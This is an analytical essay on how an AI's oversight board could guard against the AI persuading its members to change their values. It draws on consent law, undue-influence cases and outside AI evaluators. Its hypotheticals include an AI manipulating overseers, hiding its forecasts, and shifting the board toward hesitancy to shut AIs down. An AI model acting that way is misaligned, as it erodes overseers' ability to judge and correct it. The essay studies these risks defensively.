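The board should choose the asker without the AI's help, because an AI that can predict people could recommend the person most likely to present its request warmly. The AI should not assess her work afterwards either. The board should pay her the same whatever the answer. A strong view about animals would also give her a stake in the answer, so neither a livestock farmer nor an animal rights campaigner would be suitable. An outside organization that evaluates AI systems could supply the asker if it met the same conditions.

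Recruitment targets show why nobody should judge the asker by how many members agree. The board could instead have each member explain, before voting, what they would be permitting, how it might affect them and how they could stop it. If a member can explain all this, the asker has done her job, even if the member then votes no.

The asker should write the request herself. A checklist like ProtecT's ensures that she leaves nothing important out, but whoever writes the list influences what people think about. Even well-meaning researchers find it hard to avoid this influence. *Improving design and conduct of randomised trials* (Donovan, Mills and colleagues, 2002) describes how ProtecT used qualitative research to improve recruitment, and the *BMJ* published it alongside a commentary on the difficulty of giving patients unbiased information. The AI could correct factual errors in her draft,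 as long as she keeps a record of its corrections for the members to see.

She should also present the hearing as one of several options, as some cancer physicians do with clinical trials. The board could invite a human expert to argue for animals, give members a reading list, or decide not to take up the subject. If members vote only on the AI's proposal, they may not realize that they could hear much the same case from someone else.

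The asker needs the authority to change the request or refuse to deliver it. *Empirical research related to the ethics of pragmatic clinical trials*, a review of studies on trials conducted in ordinary care, reports that physicians felt uncomfortable being expected to help with recruitment without having been consulted about the design. An asker who can only pass on the AI's proposal would be in a similar position, and the members might reasonably see her as the AI's messenger.

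### When the asker knows less than the AI

A research coordinator told Morain and colleagues that no amount of research experience could replace a physician's training when patients ask in-depth questions. The gap between the board's asker and a very capable AI would be wider than the one between a coordinator and a physician. If a member asks how the hearing is likely to affect her, the asker may have no idea.

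The asker's ignorance could also create a loophole. In DeGrazia and Millum's example of Diego's sore neck, suppose that the osteopath knows the danger and sends the friend, who doesn't, to ask. The friend hides nothing, but the osteopath still controls Diego's decision by withholding the risk. An AI could likewise keep its forecast from the board by not telling the asker. It should therefore have the same duty to disclose as if it had asked for consent itself. If it expects the hearing to convert eight members, it must tell the asker, and she must tell the board.

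When the asker cannot answer a member's question, she can send it to the AI in writing and give every member the same reply. Someone who knows the subject should check the reply first. This is slower than a conversation, and a member with an unusual worry may get a less helpful answer. But it makes it harder for the AI to adapt its case to each member.

The asker is also the first person the AI can persuade. If its briefing convinces her that the hearing is important, she may become a sincere advocate who no longer notices that she is taking sides. A short written briefing gives the AI less opportunity to persuade her than a series of meetings. She could also write down her opinion of the hearing before and after reading the briefing. If her opinion changes a lot, the board should consider finding someone else to ask.

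### Giving members room to refuse

One cancer physician in the interviews almost never asks for consent on the day he first mentions a trial. His patients go home to think about it, and some come back saying that a husband or mother objects, which gives them an easy way to refuse. Whoever asks the board for consent could similarly leave a week between the request and the vote, so that members can talk to people who have had no contact with the AI.

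The independent person should collect the votes privately and tell the AI only the result. This avoids the problem that arises when physicians learn what their patients decided. It also keeps the AI from finding out which members to try to persuade next. If the hearing consists of written reports, she can distribute them to the members who agreed to read them, so that the AI does not learn who declined.

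### Influence that began before the request

Having an independent person ask removes only the influence the AI has while asking. In the earlier example, eight board members would agree if the AI asked and six if an ordinary person did. Suppose the AI's reports over the past year have pointed out how many animals each board decision affects, and only three of the six would have agreed without those remarks. The AI is then responsible for five of the eight yeses, and changing the asker removes only two of them. The vote is now six to four in favor, and an outsider who sees that a neutral person ran it may not think to check for earlier influence.

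The board can learn only a limited amount by asking whether a member would have agreed if someone else had made the request. In this case, someone else did make it and she agreed, but her interest in the subject may still have come from the AI.

Earlier influence does not always invalidate consent. If a member read the AI's figures, checked them against other sources and decided that the subject deserved the board's time, she has reasons of her own. Her reasons would be much weaker if she had only seen animals mentioned every week until a hearing seemed overdue.

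To help members tell the difference, the asker can review the AI's past reports and conversations, list what it has told members about animals, and attach the list to the request. Some members may reconsider if they see that the AI raised the subject unprompted in thirty of its last forty reports. The list will not show what the AI left out. The AI may have described the suffering of farm animals many times without mentioning what a change in the board's standards would cost, so someone else should supply the missing information before the members vote.

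## Requiring independent advice before the answer

An independent adviser owes loyalty only to the member and speaks to her before she votes. Unlike the asker, he is free to tell her to vote no. Under the law of undue influence, English courts can set aside a transaction that one party improperly influenced another to make. For more than a century, judges applying this law have looked for independent advice when someone signs away property at the request of a person she trusts.

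In *Huguenin v Baseley* (1807), a widow had settled property on a clergyman who managed her affairs. Lord Eldon, who decided the case, wanted to know "how the intention was produced", not just whether she had known what she was doing. Lord Nicholls repeated these words in the leading modern judgment, the House of Lords' *Royal Bank of Scotland v Etridge (AP)* (2001), and wrote that the court will not let a transaction stand if the intention was produced by unacceptable means. Williams's test also depends on the causes of a person's acceptance, but judges have had to decide what to do when nobody can see those causes.

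### When a court presumes influence

Unacceptable means include threats and taking advantage of another person's trust. Lord Nicholls pointed out that a trusting person may be inclined to agree to whatever the other proposes, so there may be no act of persuasion for a witness to describe. A court can therefore infer undue influence if one party trusted or depended on the other and the transaction calls for an explanation because ordinary motives, such as friendship or family affection, do not readily account for it. The party defending the transaction must then produce evidence that the consent was free.

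In an 1881 case, an impoverished father got his inexperienced children to put up their inheritance as security for his mortgage debts. The judge found no direct evidence of pressure, but the father never came to court to explain himself, and the children won. The rule applies only when a deal needs explaining, so that courts don't have to investigate every Christmas present from a child to a parent. The explanation has to be better when the deal is worse for the trusting party.

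For some relationships, including doctor and patient or solicitor and client, judges take it for granted that one party had influence over the other. The doctor or solicitor can still show that he did not abuse it. Marriage is not one of these relationships, because wives often give their husbands large benefits out of affection.

The board's vote would probably meet both conditions. Its members have acted on the AI's reports for years, and it is odd for supervisors to invite the party they supervise to work on their values. A vote to change the format of the reports would be more like the Christmas present. The law concerns property and contracts, so no court would apply it to the hearing, but the board can borrow its burden of proof. The AI's side would then have to show that the vote was free, without a member who had doubts first having to prove that the AI had swayed her. Argument alone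 would not be enough, because the vote is in doubt due to the AI's skill in argument.

Judges have described the basis of the rule differently. Lord Nicholls wrote that undue influence means someone has misused influence. But in 2022 the Privy Council, which hears appeals from some Commonwealth countries, endorsed an earlier judge's view that a court may set a transaction aside even if nobody could criticize the conduct of the person who gained (quoted in Hill, 2025, *Undue Influence*, a barrister's digest of the cases). Ho (2002), in *Undue Influence*, regrets that the House of Lords did not say whether the rule rests on the stronger party's conduct or the weaker party's impaired consent. Impaired consent is the more useful basis for the board, because the AI may have meant well. The influenced person also need not have lost anything by the transaction.

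The main way to show that someone consented freely is to prove that they first had competent independent advice, usually from a lawyer. In the decision that Hill quotes, the Privy Council added that such advice is neither necessary nor conclusive. In *Hammond v Osborn* (2002), the Court of Appeal wanted proof that a donor had acted only after "full, free and informed thought".

Independent advice can inform a person without freeing her from the persuader's influence. Lord Nicholls observed that a person may fully understand what a large gift will mean for her and still be acting under someone else's influence. A board member might correctly explain what the permission would let the AI do and how she could stop it, but vote yes because months of the AI's reports have made her feel that refusing would be cowardly. Having members explain the permission in their own words will show the asker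 who has misunderstood it, but may not show her that this member has been influenced.

### A wife, a bank and a solicitor

*Etridge* combined eight appeals about wives who had put up their share of the family home as security for their husbands' business debts. In seven of them, a bank tried to enforce the security and the wife argued that she had signed under her husband's undue influence. In the eighth, a wife sued the solicitor who had advised her. The banks had not pressured the wives, so the judges had to decide when a bank may rely on a signature that the husband may have obtained improperly.

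In the board's case, the AI is in the husband's position and the members are in the wife's. The bank corresponds to whoever acts on the members' consent, such as a company that operates the AI and would schedule the hearing.

The law puts the bank "on inquiry" whenever one partner offers to guarantee the other's debts. The phrase is misleading, because the bank does not have to inquire into anything. It has to take steps that make undue influence less likely. If it does not, and the wife later proves that her husband unduly influenced her, she can escape the guarantee. The House of Lords set out the steps for future cases:

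1. The bank writes directly to the wife. It says that it wants written confirmation from a solicitor acting for her, and that the purpose is to stop her from later disputing that the documents bind her. She chooses the solicitor.
2. The bank sends the solicitor the amount, purpose and terms of the loan and the size of the husband's debts. If the husband refuses to allow this, the loan cannot go ahead. If the bank suspects that he has misled or pressured her, it must tell the solicitor why.
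3. The solicitor meets her face to face, without her husband, and explains in plain language what could happen if she signs. She could lose her home or go bankrupt.
4. They discuss how serious the risk is, including what she owns and what else could repay the debt.
5. The solicitor tells her clearly that the decision is hers alone.
6. He asks whether she wishes to proceed or would like him to negotiate, for example for a lower limit on what she might owe. He sends the bank his confirmation only if she authorizes it.

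The solicitor cannot veto the guarantee. Lord Nicholls relied on a 1911 judgment which held that independent advice does not mean independent approval. A wife may make an unwise guarantee for reasons of her own. The solicitor must stop acting for her only in exceptional cases, when someone is obviously doing her a grave wrong.

The Court of Appeal would have gone further and required the solicitor to satisfy himself that the wife was free from improper influence, and to stop acting for her if he was not satisfied and she still wanted to sign. The House of Lords rejected this because the questions would outrage many wives, solicitors usually lack the information to answer them, and every couple would pay for an investigation that only a small minority needed.

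As a result, a solicitor can follow all the steps and learn only that the wife understands the documents, whereas the doctrine is about Lord Eldon's question of how her intention was produced. Lord Bingham, another of the judges, expected the steps to remove almost all risk that a husband had misled his wife about the facts, but only to reduce the risk that he had coerced her. Lord Nicholls thought that only a ban on such guarantees would protect every wife.

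This compromise makes more sense for ordinary bank loans than for the board. A request to argue about the overseers' values should be rare, and only ten people have to answer it. Members of an oversight board can hardly take offense if an adviser asks why they want the hearing. The main remaining problem is that the adviser may have too little information. With a record of what the AI has told each member, he can at least attempt the fuller inquiry that the Court of Appeal wanted.

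### How the advice fails

The wives' lawyers told the House of Lords that independent advice had become a charade, and that everyone, including the banks, knew it was often perfunctory. Eight years earlier, in *Barclays Bank v O'Brien*, the judges had wanted the bank itself to meet the wife in private. Banks declined and left the explaining to solicitors, because customers might later claim that a manager had promised them something at the meeting. Ho writes that banks and solicitors often met the earlier requirements by "a ritual reliance on formality".

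In *Judgment*, a chapter in a collection of feminist judgments, the legal scholar Rosemary Auchmuty (2010) writes as if she had been one of the judges in *Etridge* and shows what the ritual looked like. She welcomes the new steps but would have decided three of the appeals differently, in favor of the wives.

Mrs Etridge's solicitor got her signature without explaining anything, then told the bank that he had. The bank released the money before his certificate arrived. Mrs Gill did receive advice, and the trial court found it competent, but she and her solicitor both believed the guarantee was limited to £36,000 when it was for £100,000. Her husband had almost certainly given them the wrong figure, and the bank had not sent the solicitor the right one. Auchmuty compares the solicitor to a junior doctor who obtains a patient's consent without knowing that the operation is unusually dangerous.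 A clerk asked Mrs Coleman's husband whether he had explained the documents to her and, when he said yes, asked her to sign.

All three women signed under the older practice, so their cases cannot show how well the 2001 steps work. The new steps would have helped Mrs Gill, since the bank must now send the solicitor the figures. Mrs Coleman would have been entitled to a meeting without her husband. But the steps would do less for someone in Mrs Etridge's position, because a bank may still assume that the wife's solicitor has done his job unless it knows otherwise. The solicitor's certificate therefore protects the bank just as well when the advice was bad, though the wife can sue the solicitor. Lord Nicholls's reason for this rule was that the bank should have no control over what the solicitor tells her in confidence.

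A company that wanted the hearing to go ahead would have the same incentive to collect ten certificates and ask nothing more. Members whose values had changed might no longer think anything had gone wrong, so the right to sue an adviser would be of little use to them. If the advice turns out to have been missing or misinformed, the permission itself should therefore lapse.

Mrs Etridge won only £2 in damages from the solicitors because the trial judge thought she would have signed anyway. The judge's question resembles asking whether a board member would have agreed if someone else had made the request. The Court of Appeal agreed, reasoning that the family would otherwise have lost their deposit of about £50,000 and had nowhere to live. Auchmuty replies that they could have rented a house, and that nobody can know what Mrs Etridge would have chosen because she never had the chance to choose.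 Much of the pressure came from the family having already sold their previous home, so even good advice on the day she signed might have come too late. The board's adviser should therefore see the members before anyone has cleared the calendar or announced the hearing.

*Etridge* also allows the wife's solicitor to act for her husband or the bank. Lord Nicholls accepted that she might be less open with her husband's solicitor, who might put her interests second without realizing it. But a separate solicitor costs more, and some wives prefer a family solicitor they know. He decided that the advantages of sharing a solicitor outweighed the risks, provided that the solicitor checks for conflicts of interest and withdraws if one arises.

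The equivalent for the board would be an adviser whom the AI's developer also employs. Someone who knows the AI's earlier work may ask better questions about it. Cost is a weak argument for using such an adviser when only ten people need advice. Unconscious bias is also hard to detect from inside, as with research nurses who come to want volunteers as much as the physician does. An outside adviser could learn about the AI's work from the record more easily than an employee could set aside his employer's influence.

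### Which requests should trigger the advice

For more than twenty years after *Etridge*, it was unclear what a bank should do when a couple borrowed partly for themselves and partly to pay one partner's debts. The UK Supreme Court's *Waller-Edwards (Appellant) v One Savings Bank Plc (Respondent)* (2025) settled this. Catherine Waller-Edwards was emotionally vulnerable when she began a relationship in 2011, but she owned her home outright and had substantial savings. Her partner persuaded her to exchange both for a house he was building. In 2013 he remortgaged that house for £384,000. Of this, £39,500 was supposed to pay off his car loan and credit card.

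The trial judge found that she had entered into the remortgage under his undue influence. But three courts in turn held that the bank had not been on inquiry, because this was a joint loan. The Court of Appeal looked at the loan as a whole and asked, as a matter of degree, whether it was for his purposes or their joint purposes. Rowan (2025), in *Economic abuse, the bank, and the devil in the detail*, criticized that decision as a missed opportunity to reconsider what banks should do for possible victims of economic abuse.

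In June 2025, the UK Supreme Court unanimously reversed it. A bank must now follow the *Etridge* steps whenever it can see that more than a trivial part of a joint loan will pay only one partner's debts. In this case, about a tenth of the loan did. The court reasoned that guaranteeing someone else's debt is just as risky when it comes with a joint loan. It also thought lenders should not have to estimate a risk that varies from couple to couple when the steps are simple and cheap.

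A board could adopt the same kind of rule. Suppose the AI asks to redesign its reports, add a monthly summary and hold one discussion of how much animals matter. Most of this request is about paperwork. Under a test of degree, someone would have to judge whether the discussion was important enough to need an adviser, and the AI could present the package in a way that made the discussion seem minor. Under the stricter rule, any request that includes an attempt to change the overseers' values would require independent advice. Advisers would sometimes spend time on harmless proposals, but that seems acceptable.

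The rule for lenders did not prevent Waller-Edwards from giving up her mortgage-free home and her savings in an exchange before the bank's remortgage. The board's trigger would likewise miss the AI's ordinary reports.

### Advice that nobody can turn down

In England, whether a wife received independent advice matters in court only if she can also prove undue influence, and a bank may lend without that advice at its own risk. A husband can still tell his wife that the meeting is a formality, or suggest that they use his solicitor. California has a stricter rule for young people in police custody. Under *Welfare and Institutions Code section 625.6*, published by Public.Law, anyone aged 17 or younger in custody must consult a lawyer in person, by telephone or by video before police question them and before they waive any *Miranda* rights. The statute provides that the consultation "may not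 be waived," and the Santa Clara County Public Defender's Office's *Initial police contact and Juvenile Miranda Laws* adds that a parent cannot waive it either. The law originally covered children up to 15, and the legislature later extended it to 16- and 17-year-olds, according to the *Early Access to Legal Counsel for Youth Implementation Study* (2023).

The ban on waiving the consultation matters because an optional safeguard depends on the same judgment it is meant to protect. Most adult suspects give up their right to a lawyer when the police ask. If the AI can persuade a member to agree to the hearing, it can probably also persuade her to skip the hour with an adviser, perhaps just by remarking that most of her colleagues haven't felt the need for one. Optional advice also tends to miss the members whose votes most need a second look. If the AI has already convinced four of the ten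 members that the hearing is obviously a good idea, those four have the least reason to make an appointment.

The young person can still waive the other rights after talking to the lawyer. The rule removes only the choice to go without advice, so it is compatible with the principle in *Etridge* that the client decides.

Such a rule is more debatable for adults. Sahdev's *Juvenile Miranda Waivers and Wrongful Convictions* argues for mandatory consultation largely because adolescents are worse than adults at weighing risks and resisting pressure. The board's members are competent adults, and some may find a compulsory adviser insulting. But the reason for requiring one is the AI's abilities, not any immaturity in the members. The requirement is also a small imposition, provided it is limited to one conversation.

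Sahdev cites a study of people whom DNA evidence later cleared. False confessions featured in 68 of 330 cases, and juveniles made more than a third of those confessions. Every suspect in the study's 28 newly added cases had waived their *Miranda* rights, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because suspects who refuse to talk seldom confess.

Her stronger evidence concerns the alternative, letting judges decide afterwards whether a waiver or confession was voluntary. Brendan Dassey was 16 when he confessed to taking part in a murder. A Wisconsin court found the confession voluntary, noting that he had sat on a couch and that the police had offered him food and breaks and spoken in normal tones. A federal magistrate judge applied the same test and found it involuntary, noting that no adult was there to look after his interests and that the investigators had repeatedly suggested they were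 looking after them. An appeals panel agreed with the magistrate, but the full appeals court reversed the panel. A board that waits until after the hearing to ask whether its members consented freely can expect similar disagreement, while it is much easier to establish whether each member saw an adviser.

Under California's rule, a young person cannot waive the consultation, but if police skip it, a court may still admit the young person's statements. The court must consider the failure when it decides whether to admit them, but the section does not require it to exclude them. Police may also skip the consultation when they reasonably believe they need information to protect life or property from an imminent threat, as long as they ask only what is necessary for that purpose. For the board, a vote by a member who has not seen the adviser should not count.

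The research organization NORC interviewed public defenders in 13 California counties. Most consultations took place by phone, because a lawyer might need hours to reach a police station. The lawyers preferred to meet in person, partly because they often could not rule out that police were listening. Many of their offices had received no extra money for the work. An adviser who spoke to board members over a system the AI helps to run would have the same privacy problem, and a face-to-face meeting, as in *Etridge*, is the obvious remedy.

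Washington State goes further by also requiring access to a lawyer before a young person agrees to an evidentiary search. The Washington State Office of Public Defense (2023) instructs police that the lawyer will tell them the young person's decision. If the lawyer says the young person is asserting their rights, the inquiry ends. Officers must never ask what the two discussed. The young person therefore does not have to refuse an officer face to face. In the phone experiments, few people managed to refuse even a student that way. A board member could likewise let her adviser communicate her refusal.

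No published figure seems to show how often young people still waive their rights after consulting a lawyer. Axios' *New hotline has connected kids to lawyers more than 3,000 times* (2023) reports how often Washington's hotline had been used by that August, but not what the callers decided. In California, NORC recommends collecting data on outcomes. Eighteen states have introduced bills on *Miranda* rights for young people and three have passed them, so lawmakers are acting without knowing how much the advice affects young people's decisions.

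The missing figure would also be hard to interpret, because defense lawyers usually tell suspects to say nothing, and a sharp fall in waivers would partly reflect how persuasive the lawyers were. The board's adviser could likewise frighten members into refusing a hearing they would otherwise have wanted. Wrongly refusing is easier to repair than wrongly agreeing, because a refusal leaves the members' values as they were and someone can ask again. Members could write down how they intend to vote before and after seeing the adviser. If all ten gave the same answer afterward, the board would have a reason to examine the adviser too.

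## Setting up consent between an AI and its overseers

A board has to use these safeguards in order, because a neutral request does little good once the AI has argued its case. The seven steps below apply them to the hearing about animals. The board should adopt the steps before the AI makes any request, and it should not be able to vote later to skip one.

1. An independent asker writes the request in her own words, so that the AI cannot pick the wording most likely to win. The asker has failed if her text repeats the AI's phrases, or if members can guess from it how she would like them to vote.
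2. The default is no, and refusing costs nothing. Pistilli and Trevelin (2025), in *Can AI be Consentful?*, a chapter on consent to the use of personal data, quote a European rule that consent takes "a clear affirmative act". By the same rule, a member who abstains or misses the vote has not agreed. This makes it harder for the AI to benefit from members' inattention or their wish to avoid trouble. The board should be suspicious if the AI's ordinary reports get thinner after a refusal.
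3. Members answer before they hear any of the argument, while it cannot yet have affected their judgment. The request gives the subject, the length and the number of members the AI expects to convert, but no reasons for caring about animals. Each member also writes down what she thinks the AI will argue. If several can already recite its case, the persuasion began before the vote.
4. The permission fixes the topic, the duration and the decisions it excludes, because otherwise members cannot know what they are permitting. Here it covers four written reports on farmed animals over four weeks, and excludes the board's powers and its standard for judging the AI. A report that strays from the topic is a breach, even if the members found it interesting.
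5. Some members have no contact with the AI until the permission ends, so that part of the board still judges by its old values. If their views move as far as everyone else's, the AI's arguments may have reached them through colleagues.
6. A clerk records every exchange, including the AI's briefing to the asker, its discarded drafts and its forecasts. Members whose values have changed may not remember how it happened. The record is no use if it has gaps, or if it is so long that the board asks the AI to summarize it.
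7. The consent expires after four weeks, and any member can withdraw hers sooner, so that members whom the AI has persuaded cannot prolong the hearing. If those who stop reading feel they have to apologize, stopping is not as free as it should be.

### Repeated requests and drifting topics

A refusal should also stop the AI from asking again for some time, perhaps a year. In the invented figures for a plain request, the board agreed to a bad hearing 20 percent of the time. If the AI could ask five times and the board considered each request afresh, the AI would get at least one yes 67 percent of the time (1 − 0.80⁵). A real board would remember its earlier refusals, which might make it firmer or wear it down. The asker should tell the AI only that the board declined, because the members' reasons would show the AI which objections to answer next time.

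The topic is harder to limit than the duration. Pistilli and Trevelin imagine a voice actor who lets a company use her recordings for audiobooks. The model trained on them could also make her voice endorse a politician or give financial advice. Arguments about animals can likewise extend beyond their original subject. A report on which animals can suffer leads to the question of whether AIs can, and a board that came to think so might hesitate to shut one down. Even if the AI didn't plan this, the board should put the moral status of AIs on the list of excluded subjects and treat it as a separate request, much as European law calls for separate consent to each use of someone's data.

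Pistilli and Trevelin also point out that withdrawing consent does not remove a person's data from a model already trained on it. Likewise, when the board later compares members who heard the AI with members who did not, it should count a member who stopped after two reports among those who heard it.

### Members who stay out of contact

Suppose eight of the ten members agree to the hearing. The asker draws three of the eight by lot to have no contact with the AI, and the two who refused have none either, so five members read the reports. During the four weeks of reports, someone other than the AI briefs the other five on the board's ordinary business. Before the first report and after the last, all ten members write down how much weight they give to animals.

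The fair comparison is between the five readers and the three members who were willing to read but lost the draw, because the two who refused may differ from the others in ways that affect how their views change. With so few people, only a very consistent difference would stand out. If every reader moved further toward the AI's view than all three who lost the draw, luck alone would produce that result one time in 56, because there are 56 ways to choose three people from eight. If one of the three moved as far as the readers, the board could conclude much less.

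The five nonreaders can also help judge any proposal that follows. If the readers now have good reasons to care more about animals, they should be able to explain those reasons to colleagues who never heard the AI. The board could therefore require a new standard to win a majority of the nonreaders as well as of the whole board. This test is imperfect, because some true ideas take weeks to explain and a very good persuader might choose arguments that are easy to repeat.

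### A trial with two askers

Before the AI makes its request, the board could test how much the asker affects the answer. Suppose the board recruits 100 volunteers with committee experience, and each decides whether to grant a hearing about animals. The AI asks 50 of them, chosen at random, in whatever way it likes, and a neutral person using a fixed script asks the other 50. In the AI's group 40 agree, and in the neutral person's group 20 do.

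The agreement rates are 80 and 40 percent, so the asker accounts for an estimated 40 percentage points. The standard error, which measures how much this difference would vary by chance from one such trial to another, is

√(0.80 × 0.20 / 50 + 0.40 × 0.60 / 50) ≈ 0.089

Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors gives a 95 percent interval of about 22 to 58 points. The effect could be much smaller or larger than 40 points, but chance is a poor explanation for all of it.

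At least half of the yeses given to the AI, 40 of the 80 percentage points, therefore seem to depend on who asked. The share could be higher, because some volunteers might agree only if a person asked. It can't exceed three quarters, because at least 20 percent of the volunteers would say yes to either asker (80 and 40 add up to 20 more than 100). These bounds don't allow for chance.

A vote can magnify the effect. If the ten members behaved like the volunteers and decided independently, a request needing six votes would pass about 97 percent of the time when the AI asked and about 17 percent when the neutral person did. Real members influence each other, so these figures are only a guide, but they are reason enough for the board to set aside any vote the AI collects for itself and have the neutral person ask. The board should not try to correct the AI's result by halving it, because nobody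 can tell which members would have refused the neutral person.

The trial doesn't show whether the hearing is a good idea. Perhaps the AI explained its value better than a fixed script could, and the script's 40 percent agreement is too low. To find out, the board could give half of each group a request with a serious flaw, such as a clause that lets the AI extend the hearing at will. If the AI got 80 percent agreement to both versions, it would be winning votes without helping people judge the request. But each version would have only 25 volunteers per asker, so the comparison between versions would be uncertain by about 22 points either way.

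The two groups also differed in how they were asked, since one had a conversation with an AI and the other heard a person read a script. A third group, in which the AI had to use the same script, would help separate the effect of being asked by an AI from the effect of the AI's freedom to adapt. None of these groups would include people who had read the AI's reports for years or had authority over it, so the effect on the board could be larger or smaller.

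A reassuring result would be less informative than a worrying one. If 20 people in each group had agreed, the interval would run from 19 points in the neutral person's favor to 19 in the AI's, so the trial could have missed a substantial effect. If the AI recognized the trial and expected the result to decide whether it could make its own requests in future, it might also ask more plainly than it would ask the board.

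### Who could act as the third party today

Few organizations both understand very capable AIs and are independent of the companies that make them. The closest are probably the outside evaluators that have begun working inside AI companies. In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR, a nonprofit that assesses the risks of advanced models. Anthropic says evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. It also wants them to understand how evaluations can go wrong, for example when a model behaves well only while it is being tested. Anyone running the trial with two askers would find this expertise useful.

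Anthropic chose METR voluntarily and gave six METR staff equipment, office space and access to internal tools. METR can publish its findings without Anthropic's approval. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic can require redactions in categories fixed in advance, but Anthropic decides what falls within them. A Japanese news article by 春夏冬, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (2026), reports that METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. The same article describes a METR review from October, done under older terms that let Anthropic block publication. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low, but credited the models' limited abilities more than the company's safeguards. Anthropic did not block publication or make any redactions.

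Redactions had a much larger effect on METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still share its main conclusions and disclose how much they relied on the redacted evidence. When a UK parliamentary committee asked about the redactions, White (2026), Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, refused to provide the full report and accepted that this makes METR's work hard for others to verify.

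OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed in November 2026 and listed four organizations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. OpenAI chose them, and it must also approve the individual staff from Transluce. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project for which Transluce accepts no payment. Transluce controls what its report says, but OpenAI can request redactions of non-public information, and Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the complete report.

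Apollo Research has different terms. Six Apollo staff will spend four months at OpenAI, according to Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) quotes Apollo as saying that OpenAI may not request a redaction just because a finding is unfavorable. But Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work, since its main audience is OpenAI's researchers. Safety researcher Sydney Von Arx complained that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet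 and that it expects to deepen these relationships.

All of these people evaluate models and safety practices, and their published tasks do not include asking overseers for consent or advising them on how to vote. Their terms would also suit an adviser badly, because an adviser who knew from confidential tests that an unreleased model was unusually persuasive would have to be free to tell the board member he was advising. One way to allow this might be an arrangement like Transluce's, in which the company can keep findings from the public but an oversight body sees everything.

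Another difficulty is that the company helps choose the evaluators, so a company that wants the hearing could approve an asker who wants it too. Personal ties may also matter. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and argues that an accountant in that position would have to step aside. Gyges wrote this a month before Anthropic published its terms, but the terms do not change those ties. Evaluators may also have a stake in the board's answer, because an AI trying to change its overseers' values would be fascinating to study.

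A board could reasonably have evaluators run the trial, measure the AI's persuasiveness and check the record, while someone experienced in taking consent for medical studies asks for consent. Separating these jobs also means that whoever asks for consent won't later have to judge whether it was sound.

### Using a second AI

People in any of these roles may struggle to keep up with an AI that reasons better than they do, but another AI might be able to. An asker hardly needs to keep up, because she only has to ask a plain question and pass on the reply. An adviser with that ability could find what the first AI's reports leave out or spot a weak step in an argument.

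AIs trained on similar material may make similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared hundreds of models and found that they substantially agreed even when they were wrong. One pair from different companies, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer to more than 99 percent of the questions that both got wrong. More accurate models had more closely correlated errors. This is a problem for the board because the adviser most able to follow the persuader's reasoning may also be the most likely to make the same mistakes.

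*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) measured the same problem in forecasting. Across 568 questions, the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, where 0 means the errors are unrelated and 1 means they rise and fall together perfectly. Human forecasters' errors usually have a correlation of 0.1 to 0.3.

Suppose the persuading AI and the AI adviser each miss 20 percent of the flaws in the case for a hearing. If their misses were independent, both would miss only 4 percent. If the misses had the correlation found in the forecasting study, the share that both miss would be

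0.20² + 0.77 × 0.20 × 0.80 ≈ 0.16

The AI adviser would therefore reduce the undetected flaws only from 20 percent to 16. A human adviser who missed 40 percent of the flaws, twice as many, would leave about 12 percent if the correlation were 0.2. An adviser who makes more mistakes can therefore be more useful if the mistakes are different. These figures are illustrative, and a person who could not follow the argument at all would do much worse.

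Adding more AIs and taking a vote may not help. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. At least one model was right on 98.4 percent of questions. The board should therefore ask several AIs for objections and have a person check each one, including any that only one AI raises.

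Shared training may not fully explain these results. Some questions have a tempting wrong answer that would also fool people, and the human range in the forecasting study comes from earlier research. The studies measured mistakes about facts and predictions, so they offer little evidence on whether two AIs would share aims. A model from the persuader's own developer might have learned the same concern for animals, or the same reluctance to criticize a related model. Choosing an adviser from another developer is a sensible precaution, but it may not be enough, since one pair of models from different companies was closely matched. Before relying on the adviser, the board could plant errors in sample reports and count how many the adviser finds that the persuader's own model misses.

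### People outside the board

The board's new values would also affect people who never had a vote. Suppose the AI helps a food company choose its suppliers, and the board begins to judge the AI's advice partly by how the suppliers treat animals. A chicken farmer may then lose her largest contract, even though she, unlike the board members, never agreed to the hearing.

The ten board members cannot waive the farmer's rights for her, though the hearing may not infringe any of them. The AI is trying to change the members' minds, and they do not need her permission to read about chickens. Her complaint is about the board's decision, which loses her the contract, and she can fairly demand that the board use its own judgment and stay within its authority in making it.

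If the AI obtained the members' consent through its persuasive skill, the first part of that demand is in doubt. Even if every member consented freely, the board may lack the authority to adopt a new standard, because whoever appointed it probably expected it to apply roughly the old one. A trustee may change her mind about how best to serve the beneficiaries, but she may not decide on her own to serve someone else. Likewise, the members can agree to hear the AI, but they should go back to whoever appointed them before adopting a standard that gives other interests much more weight.

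Requiring consent from everyone affected would be unworkable, because one farmer could block any change and the animals could not answer. Refusing the hearing also affects others. If the board gives animals too little weight, the animals are harmed for as long as it keeps its present standard. A rule that protected outsiders only from changes to the standard would favor whatever values the board happened to start with.

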